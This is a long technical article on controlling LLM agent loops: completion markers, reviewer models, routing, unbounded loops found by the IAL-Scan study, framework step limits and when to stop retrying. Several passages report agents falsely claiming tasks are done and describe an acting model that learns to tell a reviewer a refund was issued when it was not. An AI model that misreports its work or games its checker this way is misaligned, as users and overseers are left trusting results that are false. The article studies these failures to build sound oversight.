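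This may be partly because Gpt-6-astra used the "completed" tag to mean that the customer's problem was solved, while the benchmark counted the required changes in the environment. The model never used the tag in the 18 cases where it should have handed the customer to a person, or in 42 others where the customer had not yet written something like "thanks" or "fixed". All its correct completion reports came after such a message. This explanation is tentative because Wang and colleagues used keywords to detect the customer's confirmation, but it gives developers a reason to define a success verdict by particular records.

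### A correct verdict in the wrong wrapper

The figures for gpt-6-astra depend on how its replies are parsed. The model enclosed all 1,091 of its tagged replies in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but the strict parser required the tag to be at the very end of a plain message, so the model scored 0% at every stage. Wang and colleagues obtained the figures in the table by removing the JSON wrapper and leaving the tag parser unchanged. Gpt-5.6-sol wrapped about a third of its replies, and removing the wrapper raised its mid-task accuracy from 28.6% to 42.3%.

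A controller with the strict parser would have treated the model with the most accurate mid-task reports as one that never reports. Swapping in a stronger reviewing model can cause this fault if the new model formats its replies differently. Logging the raw text alongside the parsed verdict lets a developer see the difference immediately.

Looser parsing can instead end a run too early. CAMEL, one of the frameworks in the survey, stops if its marker appears anywhere in the message, so it would also stop on a reply in which the model only says it will write the marker later. Removing a known wrapper and then applying a strict rule is safer than searching the whole reply for a word.

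### Missing reports and false ones

Conversations in τ²-bench reach some stages more often than others. To control the stage, Wang and colleagues wrote 12 short scenarios and fixed the conversation up to each point where the model had to respond. In one scenario, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After the first tool call succeeds, the model should report that work remains.

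Six of the seven models in the main test reported much less reliably before the end of the task than at the end, with gaps of 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points. The most extreme, qwen3.5-35b-a3b, reported correctly 97.9% of the time when the task was finished and 1.2% of the time when it was ready to act. The models mostly left the tag out or called the next tool when they should have reported, and wrong tags accounted for few of the failures.

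Calling the next tool is a mistake only because the instructions required a report first, and a user might prefer an agent that notifies the participants without reporting first. In a comparison of prompts with and without this requirement, adding it made two of nine models send messages less often and call tools more often at these intermediate points.

Better instructions helped only slightly. In the six models with a clear gap, telling the model the correct stage closed at most about a sixth of it. A reminder just before the reply reduced missing tags from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two points where the model could act, but the share of unwanted tool calls stayed at about half. Requiring fewer reports worked much better. When the models had to write just one marker in their final reply, they complied 99.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% when they had to write a tag at every stage.

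Asking about the current stage in a separate question also helps when a model leaves out its report. Wang and colleagues took 1,677 useful replies that lacked a tag and prompted the model to continue from where it had stopped, which recovered the correct tag in 45.1% of cases. They also asked about the current stage in isolation 2,654 times. The models always named a stage and were right 98.12% of the time. The correct answer was always "still gathering information", so the accuracy may not extend to harder stages. Still, the models answered every time, which supports using a separate review call so that the model doesn't have to choose between reporting and acting.

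In 820 cases where a model had said the task was done when work remained, asking again produced the same false answer every time. Even when Wang and colleagues removed the earlier false tag from the conversation, at most 0.6% of any model's answers became correct. A controller can therefore reasonably ask again when a verdict is missing, but a repeated verdict from the same model is weak evidence that the task is done.

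In another experiment, Wang and colleagues withdrew the tool that an unfinished step required and added a field saying that another system would handle the step. The step remained undone, yet false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. That increase reflects both changes together, but a follow-up tested them separately and found that each raised false completion. When a model has been told that another system will handle the step, its completion report may also mean that it has nothing left to do. In the booking case, an agent that loses its refund tool might report success because the finance department will pay. The controller needs a different verdict for a handover, or it will record a refund that nobody has issued.

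### From reports to finished tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of signal affects the work itself. They ran eight models through the 12 scenarios six times in a simulated environment that could check both steps of each task. One configuration required a stage marker and ended the run if it was missing. Another returned control to the user when a reply contained no tool call. A third used a runtime rule that read the environment and, if the task was unfinished, sent the model a message to continue. They tried two wordings of that message, only one of which told the model to use default values for missing details.

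| Configuration | Task finished | Ended on a missing marker | Ended on a false completion | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage marker | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Runtime rule, no mention of defaults | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Runtime rule, defaults allowed | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

The task completion rate was 13.0 points lower in the configuration with markers than in the one without. This difference can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone, because only the marker runs included reporting instructions. The marker rule was also unusually harsh, since it ended a run when the tag was missing instead of asking the model to supply it.

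Seven models did 4 to 68 points better without markers, and one did 25 points worse. The largest difference came from qwen3.5-35b-a3b, which finished 2 of its 72 marker runs because missing tags ended 69 of them. Without that model, the overall gap would be about 5 points.

The results for the runtime rule call for the same caution. Its best version finished twice as many tasks as the marker configuration, but the version that didn't mention defaults did no better than markers. Changing the wording of one message made a difference of 40.3 points, three times the gap between the two model-signalled configurations. Knowing that a task is unfinished helps only if the controller then gives the agent something it can act on.

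Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the stopping rule better by replaying the same 336 recorded runs under both kinds of rule. The marker rule ended 114 runs correctly, stopped 62 because of a missing marker and stopped 8 on a false completion. The runtime rule ended 164 correctly. The recorded behaviour was identical, so the 50 additional correct endings came from the rule, although a replay can't show how the models would have responded to different messages. Where code can read the environment state, Wang and colleagues recommend treating the model's report as diagnostic evidence and not as the only authority for stopping.

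### When the reviewer fails

A reviewer can also return nothing, for example during a provider outage. The controller still has to choose a next step, and two published systems make opposite choices.

The reviewer in Honegumi RAG Assistant must choose between "approve" and "revise" in a fixed schema. If any exception occurs, the code returns the script as final with the note "Approving by default". According to a code comment, this avoids blocking the pipeline. An answer that doesn't fit the schema would also raise an exception, so a malformed "revise" answer can lead to approval.

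The same file can also approve a script without a satisfactory review in other ways. After two revisions, it approves the next script without calling the reviewing model. If the script is empty, it returns a placeholder as the final code. In both cases, a later node that checks only whether final code exists would find some. During an outage, the share of scripts sent back would fall to zero, which could look like better quality on a dashboard.

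Approving by default may be acceptable when a person will read the script before running it. It would be much harder to defend in a booking agent, where a failed review could close the case without refunding the passenger.

*El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) takes the cautious approach in a system that runs chemistry calculations. After each calculation, a small model chooses the next step and supplies its inputs. Code derives the permitted choices from the program's type annotations and puts them into the schema for the model's answer. After a molecule's geometry has been optimised, for example, the model may choose a frequency calculation, an excited-state calculation or a molecular analysis, or it may end the run. The code rejects an unknown step or an invalid input before the next calculation begins. It also checks the graph for duplicate or mismatched names before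 the first run.

If the routing call still fails and several next steps are possible, the run ends with a recorded reason and a confidence of zero. Bai and colleagues do not let the code guess, because a guess might lead it to carry out the wrong calculation. If only one next step is possible, the code takes it and records a confidence of 0.1. Both confidence values are fixed in the code, not estimates of the chance of being right.

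The failed run ends at the same kind of node in the graph as a successful one, so the calling agent has to read the reason to tell them apart. Pearson and colleagues put the distinction in a status field, which code can test without interpreting an explanation. Their document-search example grades the evidence it retrieves, and if the evidence is still weak when the retries run out, the run ends with the status "failed".

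### Fixed rules or a model as router

A developer can also let a model make the routing decision. Audify, a project that turns text into audio, rejected this option in its design record *Quality assurance is a cyclic graph, not a central LLM agent*. A central model would have read every quality signal and chosen which earlier step to repeat. The developers imagined a reviewer asking "why is an LLM choosing between three `if` branches?" They also expected the central model to be slower, more expensive and harder to test.

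Audify still uses models where the work needs judgement, such as deciding whether a script is valid. Ordinary code measures transcription errors, the quality of the extracted text and the ratio of durations, and a fixed router chooses the next step. The same division suits the booking agent. It may need a model to decide whether an airline's reply means the fare has changed, but ordinary code can look up which node follows a "retry" verdict.

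*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a graph, to route around failed tools. In 19 scenarios from customer support, travel booking and content moderation, the system made 9 model calls for reasoning, while a ReAct agent made 123. The algorithm handled 13 recoveries without a model, but harder combinations of failures, such as three broken tools at once, still went to a model. The algorithm can find only detours that the developer has already put in the graph, and 19 scenarios are too few to show how often real failures have one.

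One compromise is to have a small model choose the next action from a fixed list. *NIOCIS* (Han, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on 1,615 recorded runs of a company's security agents. The model assigns a probability to each permitted action and generates no text, so it can't return a malformed answer. Its top choice matched the agents' actual next action in 32.2% of 3,875 test decisions. The model took about 10 milliseconds to choose, compared with 2.2 seconds for a large language model.

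The match rate is low partly because the agents often took different actions from states that looked identical in the logs, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a bad choice. More importantly, a simple table of past transitions reached 31.1%, so the trained model adds little. The fixed list of actions prevents unmapped routes but can exclude the step a task needs, and it omitted the agents' actual next action in 7.9% of decisions. Han and colleagues found that the model's most confident 15% of choices matched the agents 91.9% of the time, so a controller could accept those and send the rest to a larger model.

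The case for having a model choose the next step is stronger when that step depends on the content of an open-ended request. In one of Bai and colleagues' chemistry tasks, the router chose a frequency calculation because the user wanted Gibbs free energies, which require one. A developer could write a fixed rule for that request, but would have to anticipate every other request too. With the same main model, their system made 94.6% fewer model requests than its predecessor. It also changed the tools and data handling, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from routing.

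Model routers can also keep choosing steps without making progress. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model chose which node of a problem-solving graph to run next. On Six Fives, a number puzzle, successful runs averaged 1.9 routing decisions and failed runs averaged 4.5. The failed runs typically kept cycling through nodes until the step budget ran out, though harder puzzles may also need more steps. A fixed rule can loop just as easily if the same field keeps sending the run back to the same node. Audify therefore requires every backward edge to have a maximum number of attempts and a specified action for when they run out: keep the best result so far and flag it.

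## Loops with no effective limit

Audify caps every backward edge because a review loop may otherwise never end. The small review graph described earlier has two exits, which are verdicts that end the loop when the reviewing model returns them. They are "stop with success" and "give up", and the model may never return either. A bound is a limit that code enforces, such as a maximum number of rounds, minutes or dollars, so it ends the loop whatever the models write.

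The difference is easy to overlook because exits usually work. But each round starts from nearly the same transcript and environment, so whatever blocked the last round will probably block the next. If the payment service rejects the €80 refund because the passenger has cancelled the card, the acting model may try again and again. The reviewing model will correctly report each time that the refund is missing, so the loop will continue. A cap would hardly matter if the rounds were independent and the reviewing model had a 90% chance of ending the run in each one, because the chance of ten rounds passing without an exit would then be one in ten billion.

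### A cap on the acting model is not enough

Many developers would respond by limiting the acting model's turns:

```
repeat:
    run the acting model for at most 10 turns
    verdict = ask the reviewing model about the result
until verdict is "stop with success"
```

The acting model can take at most ten turns per run here, but the count restarts whenever the reviewer sends the work back. After 50 rejections, the acting model may have taken 500 turns without exceeding its cap. To limit the outer loop of review and revision, the system has to count something that accumulates across rejections, such as reviews, total turns or money spent.

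In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same case to explain what they call bound coverage. A turn cap on a nested agent doesn't cover an outer evaluator loop unless it also constrains that loop. They define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that can repeatedly trigger costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. Costly actions include model and tool calls, and state grows when, for example, each pass adds messages to the history.

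A program can contain an infinite agentic loop even if every run so far has ended, because the definition is based on what the code permits. Hou and colleagues also consider an untrusted user who supplies a document or request that keeps triggering errors or tool calls. Such a user needs no access to the code. The definition excludes loops that stay within a limit but make no progress, which often cannot be recognised from source code alone.

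### A tool-call loop in bisheng

One of their confirmed cases is in bisheng, an open-source platform for building LLM applications. The loop sits inside a function that sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. In simplified form, the code does this:

```
while finish_reason is empty or "tool_calls":
    reply = call the model on messages
    finish_reason = the reason given in reply
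    for each tool call in reply:
        if it is a web search:
            append reply and a tool message to messages
        else:
            break
return reply
```

The finish reason is a field returned with the model's reply. When the model requests a web search, the field contains "tool_calls", and the code extends the message history and sends it back to the model. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. The function has no maximum number of searches and no timeout, so a model that keeps searching will keep adding charges as the prompt grows.

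The `break` exits only the inner loop over tool calls. If the model's first request is for some other tool, the code appends nothing and the finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop sends the model the same messages again.

A developer using bisheng could easily miss this because the loop is inside a model wrapper, which looks like a single model call from the outside. A controller that counted calls to the wrapper would count one, however many times the wrapper had queried Moonshot.

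### How IAL-Scan checks for coverage

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for loops with no effective limit by analysing Python source code without running it. Searching for `while` statements would miss the many loops that agent frameworks create without one. In LangGraph, for example, an edge from the acting node to the reviewing node and another edge back form a loop, which the framework's own code repeats.

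IAL-Scan therefore starts by describing every project in the same terms. It records what controls repetition, where the code calls models or tools, which data grows, and where the exits and limits are. It models the behavior of eight frameworks, so it can record that a LangGraph conditional edge may run a certain node or that an OpenAI agent may hand control to another agent.

IAL-Scan builds a graph from these records. For bisheng, the loop becomes one node, the model call another and the appended messages a third, with an edge from the end of the loop back to its start. IAL-Scan then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other, and treats each group as a possible cycle. It ignores exits during this step because they show only how a cycle might stop. It keeps only cycles that the agent can reach and that repeat model calls,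 tool calls or other relevant actions. It discards, for example, loops that read pages of results or belong to tests.

For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what decides whether the cycle repeats. This may be fixed code, a model's output, a tool's result, an exception, outside data or a mix of these. In bisheng it is the finish reason, which depends on the model, so IAL-Scan records the exit but doesn't count it as a bound.

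IAL-Scan then checks whether any limit constrains that decision or the path it controls. Verified caps, framework defaults and limits set in a configuration count as coverage, but a cap that is missing, disabled, too weak or bypassed by the repeated path does not. Finally, GPT-5.5 reads the relevant code for ambiguous cases and may suggest removing a candidate, for example because it has found a firm limit. The model can't add findings, and IAL-Scan accepts a removal only if the code supports it.

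The coverage check is difficult. Hou and colleagues later rejected six findings, all of them real feedback loops that did have limits, but in places that IAL-Scan had not connected to the cycle. Two workflows, for instance, kept their step limits or fallback counters outside the loop body.

### 68 confirmed loops

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python repositories, each with at least one star on GitHub. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74. Two of the researchers inspected each one and confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects.

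LangGraph accounted for 23 loops in 16 projects, and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations among agents, for 22 in 15. The other 23 came from LlamaIndex (6), LangChain's older AgentExecutor (5), CrewAI (4), the OpenAI Agents SDK (4), Google ADK (3) and Semantic Kernel (1). The loops took these forms:

| Pattern | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with no cap | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls with no cap | 16 | 11 |
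| Conversations among agents with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop with no cap | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

The last row includes the evaluator loops that separating acting from reviewing creates most directly, but a reviewer's rejection can also appear as an ordinary retry. In a project called LiteRAG, a planner keeps asking a model for a plan, with no cap on attempts, until the code has parsed and accepted one. If parsing fails, the code catches the error and asks again. If the plan is rejected, the code sets a success flag back to false, which also leads to another model call.

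The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but this is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because IAL-Scan misses loops in frameworks it doesn't model and in unusual custom code. Its filtering is also unstable. In two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. Hou and colleagues also ran two other detectors based on GPT-5.5, one of them OpenAI's Codex agent, on the 264 projects with candidates. They checked the extra alerts and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, but they did not search the remaining repositories this way.

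The count could include loops that do have a limit, because a company may enforce a spending cap or a server timeout outside the repository, where IAL-Scan can't detect it. The study also did not measure how often any of the 68 loops had run away in use. The framework counts don't show that LangGraph is riskier than CrewAI, because that comparison would require the number of projects, and preferably of loops, that use each one. The study is good evidence that these faults exist in published agent code across all eight frameworks. It confirmed 68 of IAL-Scan's 74 findings, but that precision figure doesn't measure how many faulty loops the tool missed.

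### A retry that the framework doesn't count

The second case that Hou and colleagues examine closely comes from the published code of NVIDIA's virtual assistant blueprint. A function calls the model inside a `while True` loop. If the reply contains a tool call or usable text, the function returns it. If the reply is empty, the function adds a user message, "Respond with a real output.", and calls the model again.

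This is a sensible repair for an occasional blank reply, but it has no cap. A persistent fault, such as a content filter that removes every answer to a particular request, could make every reply blank. Each failed attempt would add another copy of the correction to the history, and the next call would include them all.

The function takes the shared state and a configuration, as a LangGraph node does. If it runs as a node, LangGraph's step limit won't stop the retries. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, ordinary code inside a node runs within that node's super-step, so LangGraph counts one step however many times the function calls the model. To limit the retries, the developer must either cap them inside the function or move the retry into the graph as an edge, where LangGraph's limit applies.

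### The limits that frameworks provide

The main frameworks offer limits that count different things:

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python | Super-steps in one run | 10,007 | Raises an error |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | Super-steps in one run | 25 | Raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns of the agent loop in one run | 10 | Raises an error, or returns an output the developer has prepared |
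| CrewAI | Iterations by an agent | 20 | The agent must give its best answer |
| AutoGen's message limit | Messages in a conversation | None; the developer sets a number | Ends the conversation |

Official documentation gives the defaults for LangGraph and CrewAI. The figure for the OpenAI Agents SDK comes from Tessl, a third-party documentation site.

According to LangChain, the default limit in Python has been 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4. The JavaScript default is about 25. Each round of the small review graph takes two super-steps, one for the acting node and one for the reviewing node, so the graph would stop after about 5,000 rounds in Python and about 12 in JavaScript.

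A run may never reach LangGraph's higher default limit. In the earlier Sonnet 5.5 cost example, the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call. By the time the prompt reached a million tokens, the model would have made about 496 calls and read 250 million tokens. At $2 per million, those tokens would cost about $500 without caching, not counting the reviewer. The graph would have used fewer than 1,000 of its 10,007 super-steps. If the model's context window were a million tokens, the run would then fail because the prompt was too long.

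This is also relevant to the 23 LangGraph findings. Under IAL-Scan's categories, a framework's default limit counts as coverage, and LangGraph has one. That limit wouldn't stop retries inside a node, and a default of several thousand steps may be too high to count as effective. Hou and colleagues don't explain how they classified LangGraph's default.

When a LangGraph run exceeds the limit, the framework raises a GraphRecursionError. Forum user nirgi noted in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* that the call then fails without returning the intermediate state. If checkpointing is on, the state saved after the last completed super-step should still be available. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a way to avoid the error. The Python version can keep a count of remaining steps in the graph's state, and a routing function can read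 it and end the run early enough to return the results.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer sets a turn limit, `max_turns`, for each run. If one agent hands the task to another, the same loop continues with the new agent, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. But a controller that starts a new run after every rejected review also restarts the turn count, as in the ten-turn example above.

Exceeding the limit raises MaxTurnsExceeded. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that they couldn't retrieve the last tool result after the error, although the agent had apparently completed some of the work. They caught the error and tried another pass, but got the same error. OpenAI now lets developers supply a function that runs at the limit and returns a controlled final output. In the documentation's example, the agent tells the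 user that it couldn't finish and asks for a narrower request. A booking agent should also list the changes it has already made.

According to CrewAI's *Agents*, an agent that reaches its maximum number of iterations must provide its best answer. A partial answer may be useful in a research task. In a booking task, the best answer might be "Your flight has been changed and your refund is on its way", which later code could mistake for a normal completion. The controller should therefore record separately that the agent reached its limit.

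CrewAI also has an optional planning stage, off by default, in which the agent prepares before it acts. If the developer turns it on without setting a maximum number of attempts, the agent "will try until ready". The default limit of 20 iterations applies to how long the agent works before it answers, so a developer should cap the planning stage separately. CrewAI sets no time limit by default, and when the context window fills, it summarises the history and continues. The iteration limit is also worth setting explicitly, because codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide, lists the default as 25 rather than 20.

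AutoGen's message limit is one of several stopping conditions that a developer can add to a team of agents. In Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the limit counts chat messages but not agent events, unless the developer includes them. An agent can therefore make many model or tool calls between messages without adding to the count. AG2, a separate project descended from AutoGen, documents two stopping settings together. One ends a conversation when a message contains "DONE!", and the other caps the number of automatic replies even if no agent ever writes "DONE!".

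Microsoft now directs AutoGen users to the newer Agent Framework, and its *Agent Framework documentation* includes a migration guide. According to the documentation, the framework checks each workflow when it is built for matching message types, reachable steps, properly created components, and duplicate or invalid connections. A cycle between an acting step and a reviewing step can pass all these checks without a sensible limit. codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework*, another third-party guide, lists a default limit of 100 iterations for the workflow builder, which would at least keep a forgotten cycle from running indefinitely.

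Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks warn developers about cycles that no limit covers when a graph is compiled or run. They also want limits to apply across every path that can restart an agent, so that a handoff or a nested run can't reset the allowance.

### Putting a limit on every cycle

The small review graph needs a step that every repeated path must pass through. The version below adds one, called `check`, along with a node for rollbacks and another that saves the results:

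```
limits = {rounds: 8, deadline: 10 minutes after the start}
used   = {rounds: 0}      # stored outside the record
record = {task, messages, verdict, outcome}

act(record):      make one acting-model call, with a timeout
                  run any tool call, with a timeout
                  append both to messages

review(record):   clear verdict
                  make one reviewing-model call, with a timeout
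                  set verdict to a permitted value or "missing"

check(record):
    add 1 to used.rounds
    if verdict is "stop with success":  outcome = "success reported"
    else if verdict is "give up":       outcome = "gave up"
    else if used.rounds >= limits.rounds or deadline has passed:

outcome = "limit reached"

route(record):
    if outcome is set:          return finish
    if verdict is "missing":    return review
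    if verdict is "roll back":  return restore
    return act                  # continue or retry

restore(record):  load an earlier checkpoint into record
finish(record):   save messages, verdict and outcome

edges:            START -> act -> review -> check
conditional edge: check -> route(record)
edges:            restore -> act,  finish -> END
```

The graph can loop by returning to the acting model, by rolling back before returning to it, or by calling the reviewing model again after a missing verdict. A counter in the `act` node would not cover the third path, which never visits that node. All three paths pass through `check`, so the graph can make at most eight calls to each model.

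The counter has to stay outside the record. If it were inside, a rollback from round 7 to a checkpoint from round 2 would reset the count to 2, and a reviewer that repeatedly chose "roll back" could keep the run going forever. The deadline stays outside for the same reason. In a service that may restart, the code should save both in durable storage that a rollback doesn't overwrite.

Each node must also have a limit on its own work. The graph checks its deadline only between nodes, so it can't interrupt a tool call that never returns. That call needs its own timeout. If `act` runs an agent capped at ten turns, eight rounds allow 80 acting-model calls. Putting an uncapped retry like NVIDIA's inside `act` would make the total unlimited again.

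LangGraph's recursion limit can serve as a backstop if it is higher than the graph's own limit. Eight rounds of three nodes take 24 super-steps, up to seven rollbacks add one each, and `finish` adds one, for a maximum of 32. The JavaScript default of 25 could therefore raise an error before the graph saves its results. A limit of 40 would be enough.

If the booking agent reaches its limit after moving the passenger to Thursday but before issuing the refund, ending the loop doesn't undo the flight change. The `finish` node saves "limit reached" as a separate outcome, along with the messages and the last verdict, so a person can see what happened and deal with the refund. The limit of eight rounds is a placeholder, and a better one would depend on how often later rounds succeed after earlier ones fail.

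## How long to retry and when to give up

The limit of eight rounds in the last graph was a guess. To set a better limit, a developer needs to know what an extra round is likely to produce, which depends on the reviewing model's mistakes as well as the acting model's.

### Retrying until the reviewer approves

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability s. The reviewer approves correct work with probability a and wrong work with probability b, and the loop ends at the first approval. If the rounds are independent, three formulas describe the loop:

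```
chance of approval in a round:     p = sa + (1 − s)b
expected number of rounds:         1/p
share of approvals that are right: sa/p
```

The first formula adds the chance that the reviewer accepts correct work to the chance that it misses wrong work. The second holds because every round has the same chance p of ending the loop. For the same reason, a die takes six throws on average to show a six. The third divides correct approvals by all approvals.

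With s = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the chance of approval is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 per round, so the loop takes about 2.4 rounds on average. The reviewer more than doubles accuracy, from 30% for the acting model alone to 66% for approved bookings, but about a third of approved bookings are still wrong.

In this model, extra rounds make an approval more likely but not more trustworthy. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the third formula in terms of odds, with an approval multiplying the odds that the work is correct by a/b. Here that factor is 4.5, whether the approval comes in the first round or the sixth. Halving b to 0.1 would raise the share of approvals that are correct to 79%, while a reviewer that never rejected correct work (a = 1) would raise it only to 68%. Errors also accumulate across steps that each need approval. By the chain formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), five such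 steps would all be correct only 12% of the time.

The result is much worse when the task is impossible. If Thursday has sold out, s is 0 and every approval is a false completion. The reviewer still catches each wrong attempt 80% of the time, but over ten rounds the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A lower cap reduces this risk and also cuts off some tasks that would have succeeded:

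| Cap on rounds | Approved when s = 0.3 | Wrongly approved when s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 20% |
| 3 | 79% | 49% |
| 5 | 93% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% |

### Late approvals deserve less trust

A controller doesn't know in advance which tasks are impossible. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled a similar situation with a mix of easy and hard tasks and an imperfect verifier. In a simple version for bookings, the reviewer is the same as before, but half the requests have s = 0.6 and half have s = 0, so the average is still 0.3.

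| Round | Chance that an approval in this round is correct | Chance that the task is impossible if the reviewer rejects again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 68% |
| 2 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 36% | 90% |
| 4 | 22% | 95% |
| 5 | 12% | 98% |

Possible tasks tend to be approved early, so impossible tasks make up a growing share of those still in the loop. From the third round on, an approval is more likely to be wrong than right, and the controller should probably give up after three rejections. The exact numbers depend on the invented mix of possible and impossible tasks, but a developer can measure the same pattern by carefully checking a sample of approved runs and grouping them by round.

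*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) provides a little evidence on whether answers approved after a retry are less reliable than approved first answers. Its retry loop approved answers that passed public tests, and separate final tests graded them. For the model Ornith, 17 of 54 approved first answers (31%) failed the final tests, as did 25 of the 69 approved across all attempts. This means that 8 of the 15 answers approved after a retry (53%) failed. For Gemma, later approvals were about as reliable as first ones (2 failures in 13, compared with 9 in 49). These samples are too small to settle the question.

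### When feedback helps and when it does damage

The simple model treats attempts as independent, but a reviewer's objection can improve the next one. If the reviewer points out that the date is in the wrong format, s might rise from 0.3 to 0.8. An approval in the second round would then be correct about 95% of the time. This is the best reason to allow another round, but it applies only if the objection contains information the acting model can use.

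A revision can also break correct work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, add two probabilities to the model: f, that a revision fixes wrong work, and d, that it damages correct work. If q is the current probability that the work is correct, then:

```
expected gain from one more revision = (1 − q)f − qd
stop when q ≥ f/(f + d)
```

The stopping point depends only on how the acting model revises. The reviewer helps estimate q. Measured stopping points ranged from 0.95 in a favourable setting to 0.29 in a difficult one, so a controller that was 60% confident should continue in the first setting and stop in the second.

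Wu and colleagues tested their rule on GSM8K problems with a prompt mismatch meant to make revision harmful. Without revision, 70.0% of answers were correct. Five compulsory revisions cut this to 11.6%, while the rule reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 revisions. Most of the 60-point gain over compulsory revision came from leaving approved work alone, since stopping as soon as most of eight reviewer votes approved already gave 69.0%. The rule's advantage over no revision was within the statistical uncertainty.

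The rule also needs calibration data, including up to 300 labelled pairs of work before and after revision. With a Llama model as reviewer, a exceeded b by only 0.03, so the votes contained almost no information about which answers were correct. The estimates failed, and accuracy dropped to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% for no revision. A cruder rule, which kept the earlier answer unless a new one won at least five more of the eight votes, scored 79.3%. A controller that can't measure its reviewer's reliability should therefore keep the best version so far instead of automatically returning the last one.

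### When errors repeat or the actor adapts

The 89% figure assumes that the reviewer judges each wrong attempt independently. If the acting model makes the same mistake every time and the reviewer always reaches the same verdict on it, the chance of a false approval stays at 20% no matter how many rounds the loop runs. In the other 80% of cases, the run stalls, with the reviewer rejecting the same mistake until the loop hits its cap.

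Asking the same reviewer again may not help either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each error its own value of b, because a reviewer catches some errors easily and almost always misses others. The most damaging errors are those the acting model often makes and the reviewer often misses.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which repeated checks make the results worse. The reviewer approves some wrong answers, 60% of them, three times out of four, and the other 40% one time in twenty. A single check lets through 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks lets through nearly 60%, because it almost always approves the answers that a single check usually approves. If 40% of all answers are correct, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 56% to 50%. If two checks made independent errors, requiring both to approve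 would raise that share from 66% to 90% with the earlier values of a and b.

The acting model may also learn what gets a reply approved. If the reviewer objects that the reply doesn't mention a refund, the acting model can add "Your refund has been issued" without issuing it. This raises b from one round to the next, and a rising approval rate can hide the problem. If a and b stayed constant and a were higher than b, approvals would rise only when the work improved. If approvals rise while the work gets worse, the reviewer's error rates have changed.

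*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that allows for such adaptation. The rule uses past runs with known outcomes to turn the reviewer's recent scores into an evidence value for each attempt. For wrong attempts, this value averages at most 1, so it can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% risk that the first approval is wrong and divides it equally over ten rounds. Each round is then allowed a 1% risk, so the controller approves only if the evidence value reaches 100. With a single round, a value of 10 would be enough, so allowing more attempts means requiring stronger evidence for each one.

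The acting model may adapt to earlier verdicts in any way within a run, but the new run has to come from the same distribution as the past ones. Replacing either model would require new calibration. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on protein design, where the reviewer was a structure predictor that takes little compute and the final judgement came from AlphaFold 3, which takes more.

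### Detecting a stalled run

A controller can often detect that a run is going nowhere without knowing whether the work is correct. The Reflexion rule described earlier looked for the same action and response several times in a row. A slightly more general version keeps a record of what the run has already tried:

```
after each round:
    key = (tool, arguments, result, relevant environment state)
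    if key has occurred 3 times:                   stop, "repeating"
    if no unmet condition has cleared in 4 rounds: stop, "no progress"
    if rounds, time or money have run out:         stop, "limit reached"
```

Counting every earlier occurrence also catches an agent that alternates between two actions, which a rule that counts only consecutive repeats would miss. The code should remove timestamps and request numbers before comparing, because they can make identical rounds look different. Some repetition is legitimate. An agent waiting for a bank to confirm the €80 refund may get "pending" five times before the status changes, so polling tools need their own limit.

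The second rule in the code catches an agent that keeps trying new actions without achieving anything. It requires a list of conditions that code can check, such as "booking is on Thursday" and "refund exists". The limits described earlier still catch stalls that neither rule detects.

For written work there may be no such conditions, but successive drafts may stop changing. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tests this in a loop where a writer drafts an answer and a critic asks for revisions. A small local model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is near zero when they mean nearly the same. After the first draft, the controller applies four rules in order:

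1. Stop if the critic's feedback begins with "APPROVED".
2. Stop if the last two distances are both below 0.06.
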